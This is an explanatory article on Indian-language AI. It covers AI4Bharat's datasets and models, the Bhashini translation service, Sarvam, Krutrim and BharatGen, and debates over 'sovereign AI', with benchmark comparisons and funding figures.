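# Indian-language AI in India: AI4Bharat, Bhashini and Krutrim

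## Why Indian languages are hard for AI, and what India means by sovereign AI

India has more than 1.4 billion people and over a hundred languages, but most AI systems work best in English. Three Indian efforts of the 2020s set out to narrow that gap. AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, collects text and speech in Indian languages and trains open models on them. Bhashini, a government mission that began in 2022, provides such models to public bodies and apps. Krutrim, a company started by the founder of the ride-hailing firm Ola, tried to build its own cloud and its own large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next and then tuned to follow instructions.

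All three efforts face the same shortage of text. They are also part of a wider Indian push for "sovereign AI", a phrase people in the field understand in different ways.

### Many languages, little text

The 2011 census identified 1,369 mother tongues in India. *IndicTrans2* (Gala, Chitale and colleagues, 2023), the paper on AI4Bharat's translation model, reports that 121 languages have at least 10,000 speakers and 31 have at least a million. The Eighth Schedule of the Constitution lists 22 "scheduled languages", which the government is obliged to develop. About 97% of Indians speak one of the 22 as a first language, so a system that handled them all well would reach nearly everybody. But the 22 belong to four families (Indo-Aryan, Dravidian, Tibeto-Burman and Austro-Asiatic). Hindi is distantly related to English, for example, while Tamil is related to neither. Speakers of the 22 languages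 also use up to 12 major scripts.

The amount of web text in a language bears little relation to its number of speakers. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) puts ten Indian languages together at 0.47% of it. That count omits the other twelve scheduled languages, including Punjabi and Odia, so the full share is somewhat higher. Hindi, with some 528 million speakers in India, makes up 0.2% of the archive. Smaller languages have less text than their speaker numbers would suggest. Hindi has about nine and a half times as many speakers as Gujarati but more than seventeen times as much text.

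A developer can raise these shares by choosing what to keep. In the multilingual version of C4, Google's cleaned selection from the same archive, Indian languages make up 7.72%. But selection adds no new sentences, and some developers have turned to synthetic text, which other models generate. The Bengaluru startup Sarvam AI used synthetic text to build the training corpus for an early model in ten languages.

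The shortage shows in the models. Vaidya and colleagues looked at more than 400 LLMs and found 28 that were usable in any Indian language, and only ten built or tuned for one. All ten covered Hindi. Based on fourteen earlier evaluations, they judged models relatively strong in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil and Urdu, and much weaker in languages such as Sindhi and Santali. Most of the tests were translated from English, so a good score is weak evidence that a model understands Indian matters. Models have improved since then. Even Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam who argues against relying on foreign AI, acknowledged this in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026).

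### Why the same greeting costs more in Hindi

A second handicap comes from how models take in text. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units the model processes. The Hindi greeting नमस्ते (*namaste*) has six characters: four consonants, a mark that silences the vowel between two of them, and a vowel sign. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses three bytes for each character, or 18 in total. The English "hello" takes five bytes, one per letter.

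Many tokenizers start with text as bytes. Training finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text, joins them into a new piece, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. If the sample is mostly English, "hello" soon becomes a single token, but few Hindi sequences are joined because they are rare. A tokenizer that had learned no Hindi would split नमस्ते into 18 pieces, and one that had learned only the separate characters would split it into six. With enough Hindi in the sample, the word would take only one or two.

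Suppose a Hindi document comes to three times as many tokens as its English translation. A provider that charges by the token will charge three times as much for it. A model that can process 8,000 tokens at once will fit only a third as much of the document in Hindi as in English. It will also answer more slowly in Hindi, since it produces one token at a time.

The variety of scripts adds to the difficulty. The Gujarati greeting નમસ્તે matches its Hindi counterpart letter for letter, but none of the characters share a code, so a tokenizer that works on the raw text cannot connect the two words. In November 2026 the developer Chariot Artificial Intelligence released IndicShift, an open-source remedy that maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters. According to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), it needs up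 to 2.5 times fewer tokens on Indian text than OpenAI's tokenizer and improves performance in Indian languages by 5% to 8% with the same amount of computing. The usual token saving must be smaller, since 2.5 is the maximum. Even so, part of the handicap evidently comes from design choices, which developers can change without finding any new text.

### What "sovereign" covers, and what the government pays for

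Sovereign AI is AI for which a country controls the data, models, computers or operation. Much of the disagreement is over whether the country must control all of these or only some.

- **Data:** who holds the text and speech that go into training, and where users' questions end up.
- **Model weights:** the parameters, or internal numbers, that training produces. Whoever has the file can run the model, alter it and keep it if the maker withdraws the service.
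- **Chips and data centres:** who makes the processors, who owns the buildings, and who can stop the supply.
- **Operation and law:** who runs the service from day to day, and whose courts and ministries can give that operator orders.

A country can control one layer of AI without controlling the others. An Indian agency that runs a foreign open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on its own servers controls how the model is run but not how it was trained. Indian developers who train their own model on American chips control the training but still depend on foreign hardware.

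The IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, has a budget of ₹10,370 crore (a crore is ten million), or roughly $1.2 billion. In July 2026, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the mission's seven pillars include datasets, models, applications, training for people and affordable computing. By then, the mission had approved 15 computing providers and granted 237 projects a total of 9.3 million hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train models, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (July 2026). It had also ordered an AI system capable of 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion calculations a second, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (August 2026).

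So public money funds data, model weights and computing time, but it does not make India independent in chips. The mission mostly subsidises time on hardware that private Indian companies own, and the processors are foreign. Sarvam's allotment, for example, was 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs for six months, according to the Wadhwani Foundation's *India's pragmatic path to large language models (LLMs)*. Running continuously, those chips would provide nearly 18 million GPU-hours, about twice the minister's total for all 237 projects. Either that total leaves out the model builders or Sarvam used far less than its allotment. For the legal layer, the government issued national AI governance guidelines in November 2025.

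### The chosen developers

According to IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*, the IT ministry picks developers through a public call for proposals, and expert committees review the proposals for originality, feasibility and fit with India's languages. Early in 2025 the ministry had at least 67 proposals, 20 of them for LLMs. Krutrim, Sarvam and CoRover.ai were among the applicants, according to Inc42's *Govt Receives 67 Proposals For Building AI Foundational Model*, which drew on a report in The Indian Express.

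Krutrim is not among the named winners. The ministry chose Sarvam first, then Soket AI, Gnani.ai and Gan AI. In September 2025 it added eight more, which Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission* lists as Tech Mahindra, Fractal Analytics, Avataar AI, ZenteiQ, Genloop, NeuroDX, Shodh AI and BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay. Those twelve match the number of LLMs the minister reported in July 2026, when he counted 20 supported proposals, the other eight being small language models. He did not name every developer of the small models, so a minor award to Krutrim cannot be ruled out entirely, but its bid to build a national LLM with public money evidently failed.

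The first four and BharatGen had specific targets. *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model* lists those for Soket, Gnani and Gan AI. BharatGen's targets came with a grant of ₹988.6 crore, almost a tenth of the mission's budget, according to The Hans India's *India Selects 8 Organisations, Including IIT Bombay, to Build Trillion-Parameter AI Model*.

| Developer | Target in 2025 | Models by November 2026 |
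|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | 70 billion parameters, for reasoning and voice | Open models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters |
| Soket AI | Open model of 120 billion parameters | EKA-1, an open model for all 22 scheduled languages and English |
| Gnani.ai | Voice model of 14 billion parameters | A speech-to-speech model |
| Gan AI | 70 billion parameters, for speech synthesis | Possibly Chariot-1, a language model and a speech synthesiser |
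| BharatGen | One trillion parameters | Several smaller multilingual models |

The entry for Gan AI is a guess. The ministry counts Chariot among the first four teams, but no developer of that name was on the 2025 lists, and Gan AI had been assigned speech synthesis. EKA-1 came out in early November 2026 with ZenteiQ's Dhīr, two models of 2 billion and 5 billion parameters that can run offline on a phone. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) reported that both developers had subsidised computing and help with research expenses.

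### Whether India should build its own models

Raghavan put the case for building in its most quotable form at the Bengaluru Tech Summit on November 17, 2026. A century ago India exported cotton and imported cloth. Now, he said, "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," and the country may become "a digital colony". The mechanism he has in mind is a loop. An Indian user's question leaves the country, a foreign company trains on it, the better model draws more users, and those users send more questions. The dependence is certainly large. ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India in May 2026 and Google's Gemini 229 million, according to figures that Dhruvaraj (2026) cites in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*

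Raghavan has models to sell, which is no reason to dismiss his argument, but the argument proves less than it seems to. If the harm is that questions leave the country, running the model in India prevents it, whoever trained the model. On the day of the speech, Sarvam itself opened Token Factory, a service that offers its own and foreign models on GPUs in India. But local hosting doesn't guarantee access to the next version. A foreign company may keep its better models closed, or a foreign government may tell it to, and if India had never trained a model, nobody there would know how. This seems a better reason for India to build its own models than keeping data in the country.

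Nandan Nilekani disagrees. He co-founded the software company Infosys and led the creation of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, and a centre at AI4Bharat is named after him. "Foundation models are not the best use of your money," he said in December 2024, according to Business Today's *'If India has $50 billion to spend...'* (2024). Foundation models are the large general-purpose models, including LLMs, on which others build products. He said that with $50 billion, India should build computing infrastructure and an AI cloud, and use existing LLMs for health care, education and government. By August 2026, he was arguing that even infrastructure eventually becomes a commodity and that the value moves to applications, where India can lead, according to IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026).

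Manish Gupta, the director of Google Research India, answered Nilekani with an example from Nilekani's own career, Aadhaar, which began with foundations and found its uses later. The analogy is limited because nobody abroad was offering India an identity system for its citizens, whereas capable language models are already on sale, and some are free to download.

Naveen Ashish and Jaijit Bhattacharya replied at more length in Outlook Business' *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*. They dispute the cost, arguing that better methods have made good models possible with modest computing. They also argue that imported models will always miss some of what is particular to India's languages and dialects. Some of the methods they list do make training from scratch cheaper. Sparse attention, for example, has the model compare each word with only the most relevant others. But pruning, distillation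 and low-rank adaptation all need a large model that somebody has already paid to train. Pruning cuts parts out of that model, distillation trains a small model on its outputs, and low-rank adaptation retunes it cheaply. These three methods therefore work equally well for the middle course that the Wadhwani Foundation recommends, adapting open models with Indian data.

The sums in dispute are also smaller than the rhetoric suggests. Nilekani's $50 billion figure is about forty times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. With that budget, the practical choice is whether to build a few mid-sized models or none.

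The government's own economists agree more with Nilekani than with its model-building programme. In January 2026 they warned in the Economic Survey's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India* that catching up with the largest models would have "prohibitive fiscal costs", especially since other countries restrict exports of the most advanced processors. They preferred smaller systems for particular sectors. But they also called passive consumption "the riskiest position of all" and saw the current efforts producing useful know-how, according to Outlook Business' *Late Entry An Edge, India Can Chase Inclusive, Resource-Efficient AI Path*. On this view, the mission's models are worth having for what their makers learn, even if the models are never among the leading ones.

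Other critics object to the label "sovereign". The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms* (2024) points out that every AI system has a supply chain, which complicates any national claim to self-reliance. Sarvam, for example, trains its models from scratch in India, but on chips from Nvidia, which invested $75 million in the company in 2026. A defender of the label can answer that no country makes everything, and that holding the weights and running the service at home still protects against an immediate cut-off, if not against a chip shortage in three years. That answer works only if the speaker says which layer is sovereign, because the word alone tells a buyer very little.

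### Sarvam and BharatGen in late 2026

Sarvam is the furthest along of the chosen developers. Raghavan founded it in 2023 with Pratyush Kumar; both had worked at AI4Bharat and helped write *IndicTrans2*. Investors valued it at $1.51 billion in 2026, and the government is to take 1–2% in return for subsidised computing, according to the Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. Its revenue rose from ₹1.5 crore in the financial year 2024–25 to ₹45.1 crore (about $5 million) in 2025–26. In November it upgraded its 105-billion-parameter model. Sarvam claims that the new version matches Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on benchmarks at a much lower price, but nobody outside the company had verified the scores when Kanchwala reported the launch in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. Flash-Lite is one of Google's small, cheap models, so even by Sarvam's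 figures the model is some way behind the most capable ones. Sarvam is still preparing its own trillion-parameter model.

BharatGen has the larger public grant but has produced less so far. Before its selection, it released Param-1, a Hindi and English model with 2.9 billion parameters, and it unveiled further work around the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 (Madgula, 2026, *All About India's Indigenous AI LLM Models*). In July, the minister gave Parliament the sizes of Sarvam's models, but he described BharatGen's only as "multilingual foundation models".

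## AI4Bharat: collecting text and speech and training open models

AI4Bharat, led by IIT Madras professor Mitesh Khapra, gives away most of what it makes, including text, recordings, test sets and trained models. Kunchukuttan (2026), in *AI4Bharat*, describes its aim as parity with English in AI for Indian languages, through open data and open-source code.

AI4Bharat says that Nilekani Philanthropies and the EkStep Foundation fund its Nilekani Centre, the government's Bhashini programme gives grants for datasets, and Microsoft, Google and Nvidia provide computing credits and research grants. The lab also trains models on Param Siddhi, a supercomputer at the state-run C-DAC in Pune. Nandan Nilekani's support fits his doubts about building foundation models, because the lab has mostly made datasets and small models for single tasks. It has too little text for much else, since Sangraha, its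 largest text collection, has 100 billion tokens in 22 languages, and Kunchukuttan estimates that a modern LLM is trained on tens of trillions.

Sarvam, the company that the lab's alumni Raghavan and Kumar founded, now competes with it.

### Building a translation corpus

A translation model learns from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. In 2023, Gala and colleagues released the Bharat Parallel Corpus Collection, the first parallel corpus to cover all 22 scheduled languages. It has about 230 million pairs, each with English on one side.

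AI4Bharat began by hiring translators. Staff picked English sentences from Wikipedia, kept the neighbouring sentences for context, and rejected any passage with a mistake. Professional translators put the sentences into 22 Indian languages, and more experienced translators reviewed the results and sent back bad translations. This produced 644,000 "seed" sentence pairs, from about 6,000 in Punjabi to 54,000 in Marathi. The team added 140,000 pairs of sentences like those people say to payment, delivery and government apps. Seven of the languages had no manually translated training data before this. One drawback is that the Indian-language seed sentences tend to read like translations, because they all started in English.

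The web supplied far more sentence pairs. The team gathered 2.1 billion sentences in Indian languages and 429 million in English, then searched for pairs with the same meaning using LaBSE, a Google model that turns a sentence into a vector, or list, of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors, whatever their language. Comparing every Indian sentence with every English one would have taken too long, so the team sorted the English vectors into clusters and searched only the nearest clusters for each Indian sentence. They kept the best match if its cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones, was at least 0.80. The search found 121 million pairs.

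Another 4 million or so came from documents that already existed in several languages, such as government press releases and the prime minister's radio talks. The team also reused older collections after checking them with the same method. One of these imitated the training data of NLLB, Meta's model for 200 languages, and about three-quarters of its 448 million pairs failed the check.

Mining works only where there is plenty of text and LaBSE handles the language well. The web search found about 27 million pairs for Hindi but none for Dogri, a language of the Jammu region, whose 24,000 pairs all came from human translators. In the finished corpus, Hindi has about 1,600 times as many pairs as Dogri. Quality also varied among the 12 languages that the team mined. For Odia, LaBSE's similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with human ratings, compared with an average of 0.47 for the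 languages tested.

The team then trained a first version of the model and used it to translate about 400 million English sentences into Indian languages and another 400 million Indian-language sentences into English. These translations became extra training data through back-translation, in which the machine's translation is the input and the human-written original is the target output. The model therefore learns to produce natural text even when its input is clumsy. Because the method needs existing human-written text in the target language, it provided 37 million extra sentences for training the model to write Hindi but only 44,000 for Dogri.

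The final model, IndicTrans2, has 1.1 billion parameters. The team trained it on all the data, with the synthetic pairs tagged, and then tuned it on human translations alone. They converted most of the scripts to Devanagari, the script of Hindi, before training, and converted the output back. This gives related words similar spellings, as IndicShift's shared letters do.

### How IndicTrans2 compared with Google, Microsoft and Meta

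Gala and colleagues mainly used chrF++, a score that compares a translation with one human reference. It breaks both texts into runs of one to six characters, single words and pairs of words. Precision (P) is the share of the translation's runs that also occur in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's runs that the translation contains, each averaged over the lengths of run. The score combines them:

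F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The usual setting is β = 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. A precision of 60% and a recall of 50% give a score of about 52, while swapping the two figures gives about 58, so omissions lower the score more than additions do. Counting characters suits Indian languages because many of them express grammar through word endings, and a word with the right stem but the wrong ending still gets partial credit.

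The lab also had to build a translation test, since none covered all 22 languages. The test, IN22, has 1,024 written sentences and 1,503 sentences of everyday conversation. Half of the written sentences come from Wikipedia, and most of the rest come from Indian government sites and digital libraries. To catch translators who copied from a machine, the team compared their work with the output of several translation systems. If a translator's work resembled one system's output much more than the others', a new translator redid it.

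The scores below are for translating IN22's written sentences from English, using each system as it was in May 2023. A dash means the system did not support the language in that script.

| Language | Training pairs | IndicTrans2 | Google | Microsoft | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 39.1 million | 56.7 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| Punjabi | 9.8 million | 50.6 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 49.5 |
| Odia | 5.8 million | 43.9 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 41.5 |
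| Sanskrit | 278,000 | 38.8 | 32.0 | – | 28.1 |
| Kashmiri (Perso-Arabic script) | 136,000 | 40.2 | – | – | 35.4 |
| Manipuri (Meitei script) | 43,000 | 44.6 | 35.0 | – | – |
| Santali | 25,000 | 33.4 | – | – | 25.5 |
| Dogri | 24,000 | 57.8 | 47.8 | – | – |
| Sindhi (Devanagari script) | 10,500 | 36.6 | – | – | – |

IndicTrans2 had the best score in 19 of the 22 languages, although it had no competitor in two of them, Bodo and Sindhi. On the languages each rival supported, it led Google and NLLB by about 4 points and Microsoft by 1.7. The version of NLLB in the test was about fifty times the size of IndicTrans2. IndicTrans2 was only about a point ahead of Google and NLLB when translating into English. Its weakest languages were Santali, Sindhi, Sanskrit and Kashmiri.

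Dogri did surprisingly well for a language with hardly any data. It scored about as well as Hindi, while Santali, with the same amount of data as Dogri, scored worst of all, though scores in different languages are not strictly comparable. Dogri probably did better because it is related to Hindi and uses the same script, so the model can apply what it learned from its 39 million Hindi pairs. Santali belongs to another language family and has its own script. Improving results for languages like Santali seems to require collecting more text.

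The size of the lead also depends on who made the test. On FLORES-200, a set of general sentences from Meta, IndicTrans2 beat Google by 0.3 points and Microsoft by 0.2 when translating from English, but lost to Google by 0.5 when translating into English. IN22 has more of the Indian content that Indian users need, but the team that made it also chose IndicTrans2's training data. Overall, a university lab seems to have matched Google and Microsoft in the large languages and clearly beaten them in several small ones.

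### Recording speech in 22 languages

The first release of IndicVoices, a speech dataset funded by Bhashini, had 7,348 hours of recordings from 16,237 speakers in 145 districts, covering all 22 languages, according to AI4Bharat's *IndicVoices* (2025). Later additions brought it to about 12,000 hours, and the goal is about 17,000. Participants used an app to read sentences aloud, answer questions, act out tasks such as placing an order, and talk to each other by phone.

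The first pilot, in the southern city of Madurai, went badly. People feared fraud when staff asked for personal details, sessions lasted up to four hours, and many answers were short or repetitive. The team rewrote its questions and gave each participant a coordinator. It had to rewrite some questions again for the countryside, where many people had never hailed a cab, and asked them to arrange transport for cattle or grain instead. Riots, curfews and internet shutdowns delayed the work in Manipur. Older Dogri speakers in Jammu were keen to take part because they wanted to pass their language on.

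Some coordinators tried to help by writing out answers for participants to read, which spoiled recordings meant to be spontaneous. A few people registered several times under different identities. Staff eventually listened to every file, checking for 23 kinds of fault, and asked participants for a short video to confirm their identity. Women who did not want to record a video could take a call from a female staff member instead.

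Transcribing the speech was even harder. A Hindi speaker talking casually says *muje* instead of the textbook *mujhe* ("to me"). Transcribers first wrote what they heard, then made a second version in standard spelling.

Spelling matters because of how researchers score speech recognition. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says *mujhe kal jaana hai* ("I have to go tomorrow") and the system writes *muje kal jaana*, one of the four words is wrong and another is missing, so the error rate is 50%. A reader might accept *muje* as a spelling of *mujhe*, which would lower the rate to 25%.

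*Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (2026) addresses this with an error rate that accepts any reasonable spelling. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro listed spelling variants for the words in IndicVoices, producing between 1.3 and 3.2 per word depending on the language. The paper also tests Gemini as a speech recogniser, which is a problem because the list may favour Gemini's own spellings. Scores on this measure are lower than ordinary word error rates, and the two should not be compared.

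### The four models of September 2026

In September 2026 AI4Bharat released four models with Bodhan AI, a centre for AI in education at IIT Madras. Business Standard's *Bodhan AI releases open-weight Indian-language AI models for education* (2026) describes them as part of a planned "sovereign" system for schools. Developers can download the weights or pay to use the models online.

| Model | Task | Languages | Built on |
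|---|---|---|---|
| Indic-Transcribe | Speech recognition | 25 or 27, depending on the version | Nvidia's Canary |
| Indic-Speak | Speech synthesis | 22, in 45 voices | Meta's Llama 3.2 |
| Indic-Translate | Translation | English to and from the 22 | Google's Gemma 4 |
| IndicOCR | Reading text in images | English and the 22 in print; English and 12 in handwriting | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 |

All four models start from foreign open weights, though IndicOCR uses a tokenizer from Sarvam. The developers' own work is in the data and the further training. This approach is much less independent than training from scratch, as the lab did with IndicTrans2, but the Wadhwani Foundation recommends it as a middle course.

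Nvidia was a partner in the release. Deccan Chronicle's *IIT Madras' CoE Rolls Out Four AI Models for Indian Languages* (2026) reports that the developers used its NeMo toolkit and further trained a speech model from its Nemotron family. However, the technical description in Bodhan AI's *Indic-Transcribe-core* names a different Nvidia model, Canary, as the base.

The speech recogniser was trained on 1.3 million hours of audio, according to Sankrityayan (2026) in *Bodhan AI Releases Four Indic Models for OCR, Translation and Speech*. That is over a hundred times the size of IndicVoices, and much of it is synthetic speech or audio with imperfect labels. The model can handle speech that mixes in English, but it is poor at identifying the language being spoken. Bodhan AI's *Indic-Transcribe-flex* gives an accuracy of 0.98 for Tamil but 0.26 for Hindi and 0.05 for Bhojpuri, which tend to be mistaken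 for closely related languages. It is better for users to specify the language themselves.

The evidence for Indic-Speak is more limited. Bodhan AI had it read 15,000 mixed-language sentences in ten languages, transcribed the audio by machine and asked an LLM whether the transcripts preserved the content. The LLM gave about 93% of the readings the top score. This test does not measure whether the voices sound natural, and the other 12 languages had no comparable scores, as Sankrityayan points out.

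The licence is more restrictive than the lab's usual terms. Anyone may use and alter the models free of charge, but a company generally needs written permission to offer them to others as a hosted service, and very large businesses need a separate agreement. In 2023 Gala and colleagues criticised Meta for barring commercial use of NLLB and released IndicTrans2 under an open-source licence. The new terms are still less restrictive than Meta's were, but the models are better described as "open weights" than "open source".

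### Specialised models against general ones

A general model such as Gemini can also transcribe, translate and read a page. Whether India still needs specialised models depends on the task and the language.

Speech recognition is where the specialised models look strongest. On Voice of India, a test of 15 languages and dialects that accepts spelling variants, Bodhan AI reports an error rate of 8.7% for the better version of Indic-Transcribe, compared with 10.7% for Sarvam's Saaras V3, 17.8% for AI4Bharat's older IndicConformer and 21.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The test was not independent, because the company Josh Talks built it with AI4Bharat and IIT Madras (Josh Talks, 2026). Bodhan AI's results also conflict with those in the paper that introduced the benchmark in April. *Voice of India* (2026) places Gemini 3 Pro ahead of IndicConformer, and ranks Sarvam Audio first in 13 of the 15 languages,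 a model that Bodhan AI's comparison leaves out. An Indian system leads in both comparisons, but it is unclear which one is best.

Other tests show a smaller lead, or none. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), a paper on another Indian-language recogniser, averages ordinary word error rates over several datasets. In Odia, IndicConformer had an error rate of 26.4%, compared with 32.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. In Bengali the rates were 22.7% and 24.7%, and in Gujarati they were almost equal.

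*Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) reports the most damaging result. On Odia speech about farming, AI4Bharat's model had an error rate of 64.8%, against 37.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35.8% for Sarvam. Google's dedicated speech service had the lowest error rate in Hindi, at 16.2%, but did worse than AI4Bharat in Odia, at 70.7%. The testers scored Gemini on the best result from among the separated speakers, which probably helped it, but Sarvam did slightly better without that. A good average over 15 languages is evidently a poor predictor of how well a model will work for a farmer in Odisha.

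The lab's 2023 translation model, IndicTrans2, still does well on single sentences. On the written part of IN22, it averages 48.6 from English and 63.1 into English. Indic-Translate, a newer model with seven times as many parameters, scores 47.7 and 60.4, according to Bodhan AI's *Indic Translate*. On whole documents, however, Indic-Translate scored 59.0 for overlap with human translations, compared with 47.4 for Sarvam Translate and 31.9 for IndicTrans2, according to figures Sankrityayan cites. IndicTrans2 was trained on sequences of at most 256 tokens, so it was not meant for long texts.

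Human judges were less favourable to Indic-Translate. They compared an earlier release of Bodhan AI's model with Sarvam Translate on about 2,200 sentences. They preferred Sarvam Translate 595 times and Indic-Translate 541 times, and rated the two equal on the rest. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Translate* says that language experts found the company's model significantly better than general models, namely Google's Gemma 3 and two of Meta's Llama models. This is a vendor's claim, and the best closed models would have been a harder test than these open ones.

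A general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, already reads text in images better than AI4Bharat's new model in most languages. Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat's *IndicOCR* (2026) reports that Gemini is more accurate in 18 of 23 languages, although the new model reads more printed words correctly on average (86.2% to 80.4%). Gemini's average is lower because it reads almost nothing in Manipuri (0.8%) or Santali (0.2%), where IndicOCR reads 83.8% and 74.7%. Without those two languages, Gemini would lead by about 88% to 87%. It also leads in handwriting, by 72.0% to 66.7%.

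Google and OpenAI have released stronger general models since these tests, so some of the remaining leads may already be gone. The gap in Manipuri and Santali is different, because a model that cannot read a script at all has to learn it from examples that someone must first collect.

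## Bhashini: the government's translation and speech service

Village councils and district hospitals rarely have the staff and processors to run the models AI4Bharat publishes, so Bhashini runs them on its servers, along with models from many other developers. A government website or an app can send Bhashini text or speech over the internet and get back a translation, a transcript or spoken audio. The name stands for "Bhasha Interface for India", and *bhasha* means "language" in Hindi and several other Indian languages.

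### The mission, its budget and its data

The idea dates from 2018, when the chairman of the prime minister's science advisory council asked for a plan to translate English scientific and technical writing. The researcher who drew up the plan recalls on IIIT Hyderabad's blog that many people doubted India could catch up with the multinationals. They did not know that the IT ministry had already paid for decades of research on Indian-language software.

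The ministry launched Bhashini in July 2022 under its National Language Translation Mission, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. The Digital India Bhashini Division runs the service. The division is part of the Digital India Corporation, a non-profit company under the ministry, according to *BHASHINI* (2025), an explainer from the government's Press Information Bureau.

The approved budget is ₹495.51 crore (roughly $57 million), according to a government reply in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament. That is about half of BharatGen's grant and less than 5% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. Actual spending is harder to establish because the ministry pays for the mission from a research heading that also includes supercomputing, quantum technology and many other areas. The table of schemes in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's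 *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026) gives only totals for the whole heading, with ₹861.90 crore spent in the first nine months of 2025–26 and ₹1,248.33 crore budgeted for 2026–27.

More than 70 research institutes have helped develop the models, according to the Ministry of Education's *AI Language Assamese and Other Languages* (2026). IIT Madras leads the speech group. *SPRING-INX* (2023) describes how its SPRING Lab hired data-collection firms by tender to record 13 Indian languages and Indian English, and how a team under KL University checked the results.

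By December 2024 Bhashini had about 246 million sentence pairs, 13,000 hours of transcribed speech, another 13,000 hours without transcripts, and 2.6 million images for training models to read text, according to a presentation by the Digital India BHASHINI Division (2024). Most of the sentence pairs probably come from AI4Bharat's corpus of 230 million. Fourteen months later the Ministry of Education gave Parliament the same total of 246 million pairs, so either the collection had stopped growing or the ministry was using an old count.

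Members of the public can contribute text and speech through Bhasha Daan ("language donation"), where material in languages that have little of it is especially welcome. By March 2026, more than 10,000 contributors had signed up to create and label data on a related platform, Bhashini Samudaye, according to Construction World's *Bhashini Samudaye Onboards Over 10,000 Contributors*. That figure doesn't measure how much they contributed.

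### One question through three models

Suppose a Tamil speaker in Delhi wants to ask a Hindi speaker whether it will rain tomorrow.

1. A speech recognition model turns the recording into Tamil text: நாளை மழை வருமா? (*nālai mazhai varumā?*)
2. A translation model turns the Tamil text into Hindi: क्या कल बारिश होगी?
3. A speech synthesis model reads the Hindi aloud.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi used Bhashini to translate his Hindi speech into Tamil as he spoke at a cultural festival in Varanasi, according to PIB's *Artificial Intelligence for Culture and Languages* (2026).

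Different institutes built Bhashini's models, so the models have to be made to work together. *LoCoML* (Maddireddy, Methukula and colleagues, 2025) describes software that does this. A designer drags models into a chain on a screen, and the program checks every link. For example, it rejects a link from a Tamil recogniser to a translator that does not accept Tamil. Small programs called adapters tidy the text between steps, for instance by removing stray characters from a scanned page.

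If no model translates directly from Tamil to Hindi, the designer can use two, one from Tamil to English and one from English to Hindi. In the developers' test, a chain with two translation models took 6.5 seconds, compared with 3.0 seconds for a chain with one. Bhashini has since said that it translates directly between Indian languages.

A longer chain also has more steps that can fail. In Tamil, *mazhai* means "rain" and *malai* means "mountain". If the recogniser mistakes the first for the second, the Hindi speaker hears a question about whether a mountain will come tomorrow, even if the translation and the voice are perfect.

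Suppose that each of the three models keeps the meaning 90% of the time, and that a failure in one has nothing to do with failures in the others. The share of questions that arrive intact is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73%. Going through English adds a fourth model and lowers the share to 66%. If the Hindi speaker answers, and the answer passes through three more models on its way back, the question and answer both survive only 53% of the time. For 90% of questions to arrive intact, each of the three models would have to succeed about 96.5% of the time.

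In practice, the models' failures are unlikely to be independent, because a long, rambling question is hard both to transcribe and to translate. If each of the three models handles 90% of questions correctly, the share that all three handle correctly must lie between 70%, if no two fail on the same question, and 90%, if all three fail on exactly the same ones.

### What the inference count measures

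Bhashini reports its use in inferences, each one run of a model on one input. In 2026 it had more than 350 models and handled text in 36 Indian languages. The figures below come from PIB, News On AIR's *BHASHa INterface for India- BHASHINI enables availability of advanced AI models* (2026), IANS's *BHASHINI AI can support multilingual access in academic, research settings* (2026) and Bhashini.

| Date | Total inferences | Rate | Indian languages for voice | Government websites |
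|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | – | Over 100 million a month | – | – |
| February 2026 | Over 4 billion | About 15 million a day | 22 | – |
| March 2026 | Over 6 billion | Over 15 million a day | 23 | Over 500 |
| October 2026 | Over 10 billion | – | 23 | Over 800 |

The totals are rough. The February total of 4 billion inferences was probably out of date, since reaching 6 billion a month later would have required about 65 million a day. Amitabh Nag, the division's chief executive, put the total at about 5 billion on the day PIB published the lower figure, according to Daily Excelsior's *Bhashini migrates to Yotta’s sovereign AI cloud*. The later growth is more consistent, since the 4 billion inferences added between March and October average about 18 million a day.

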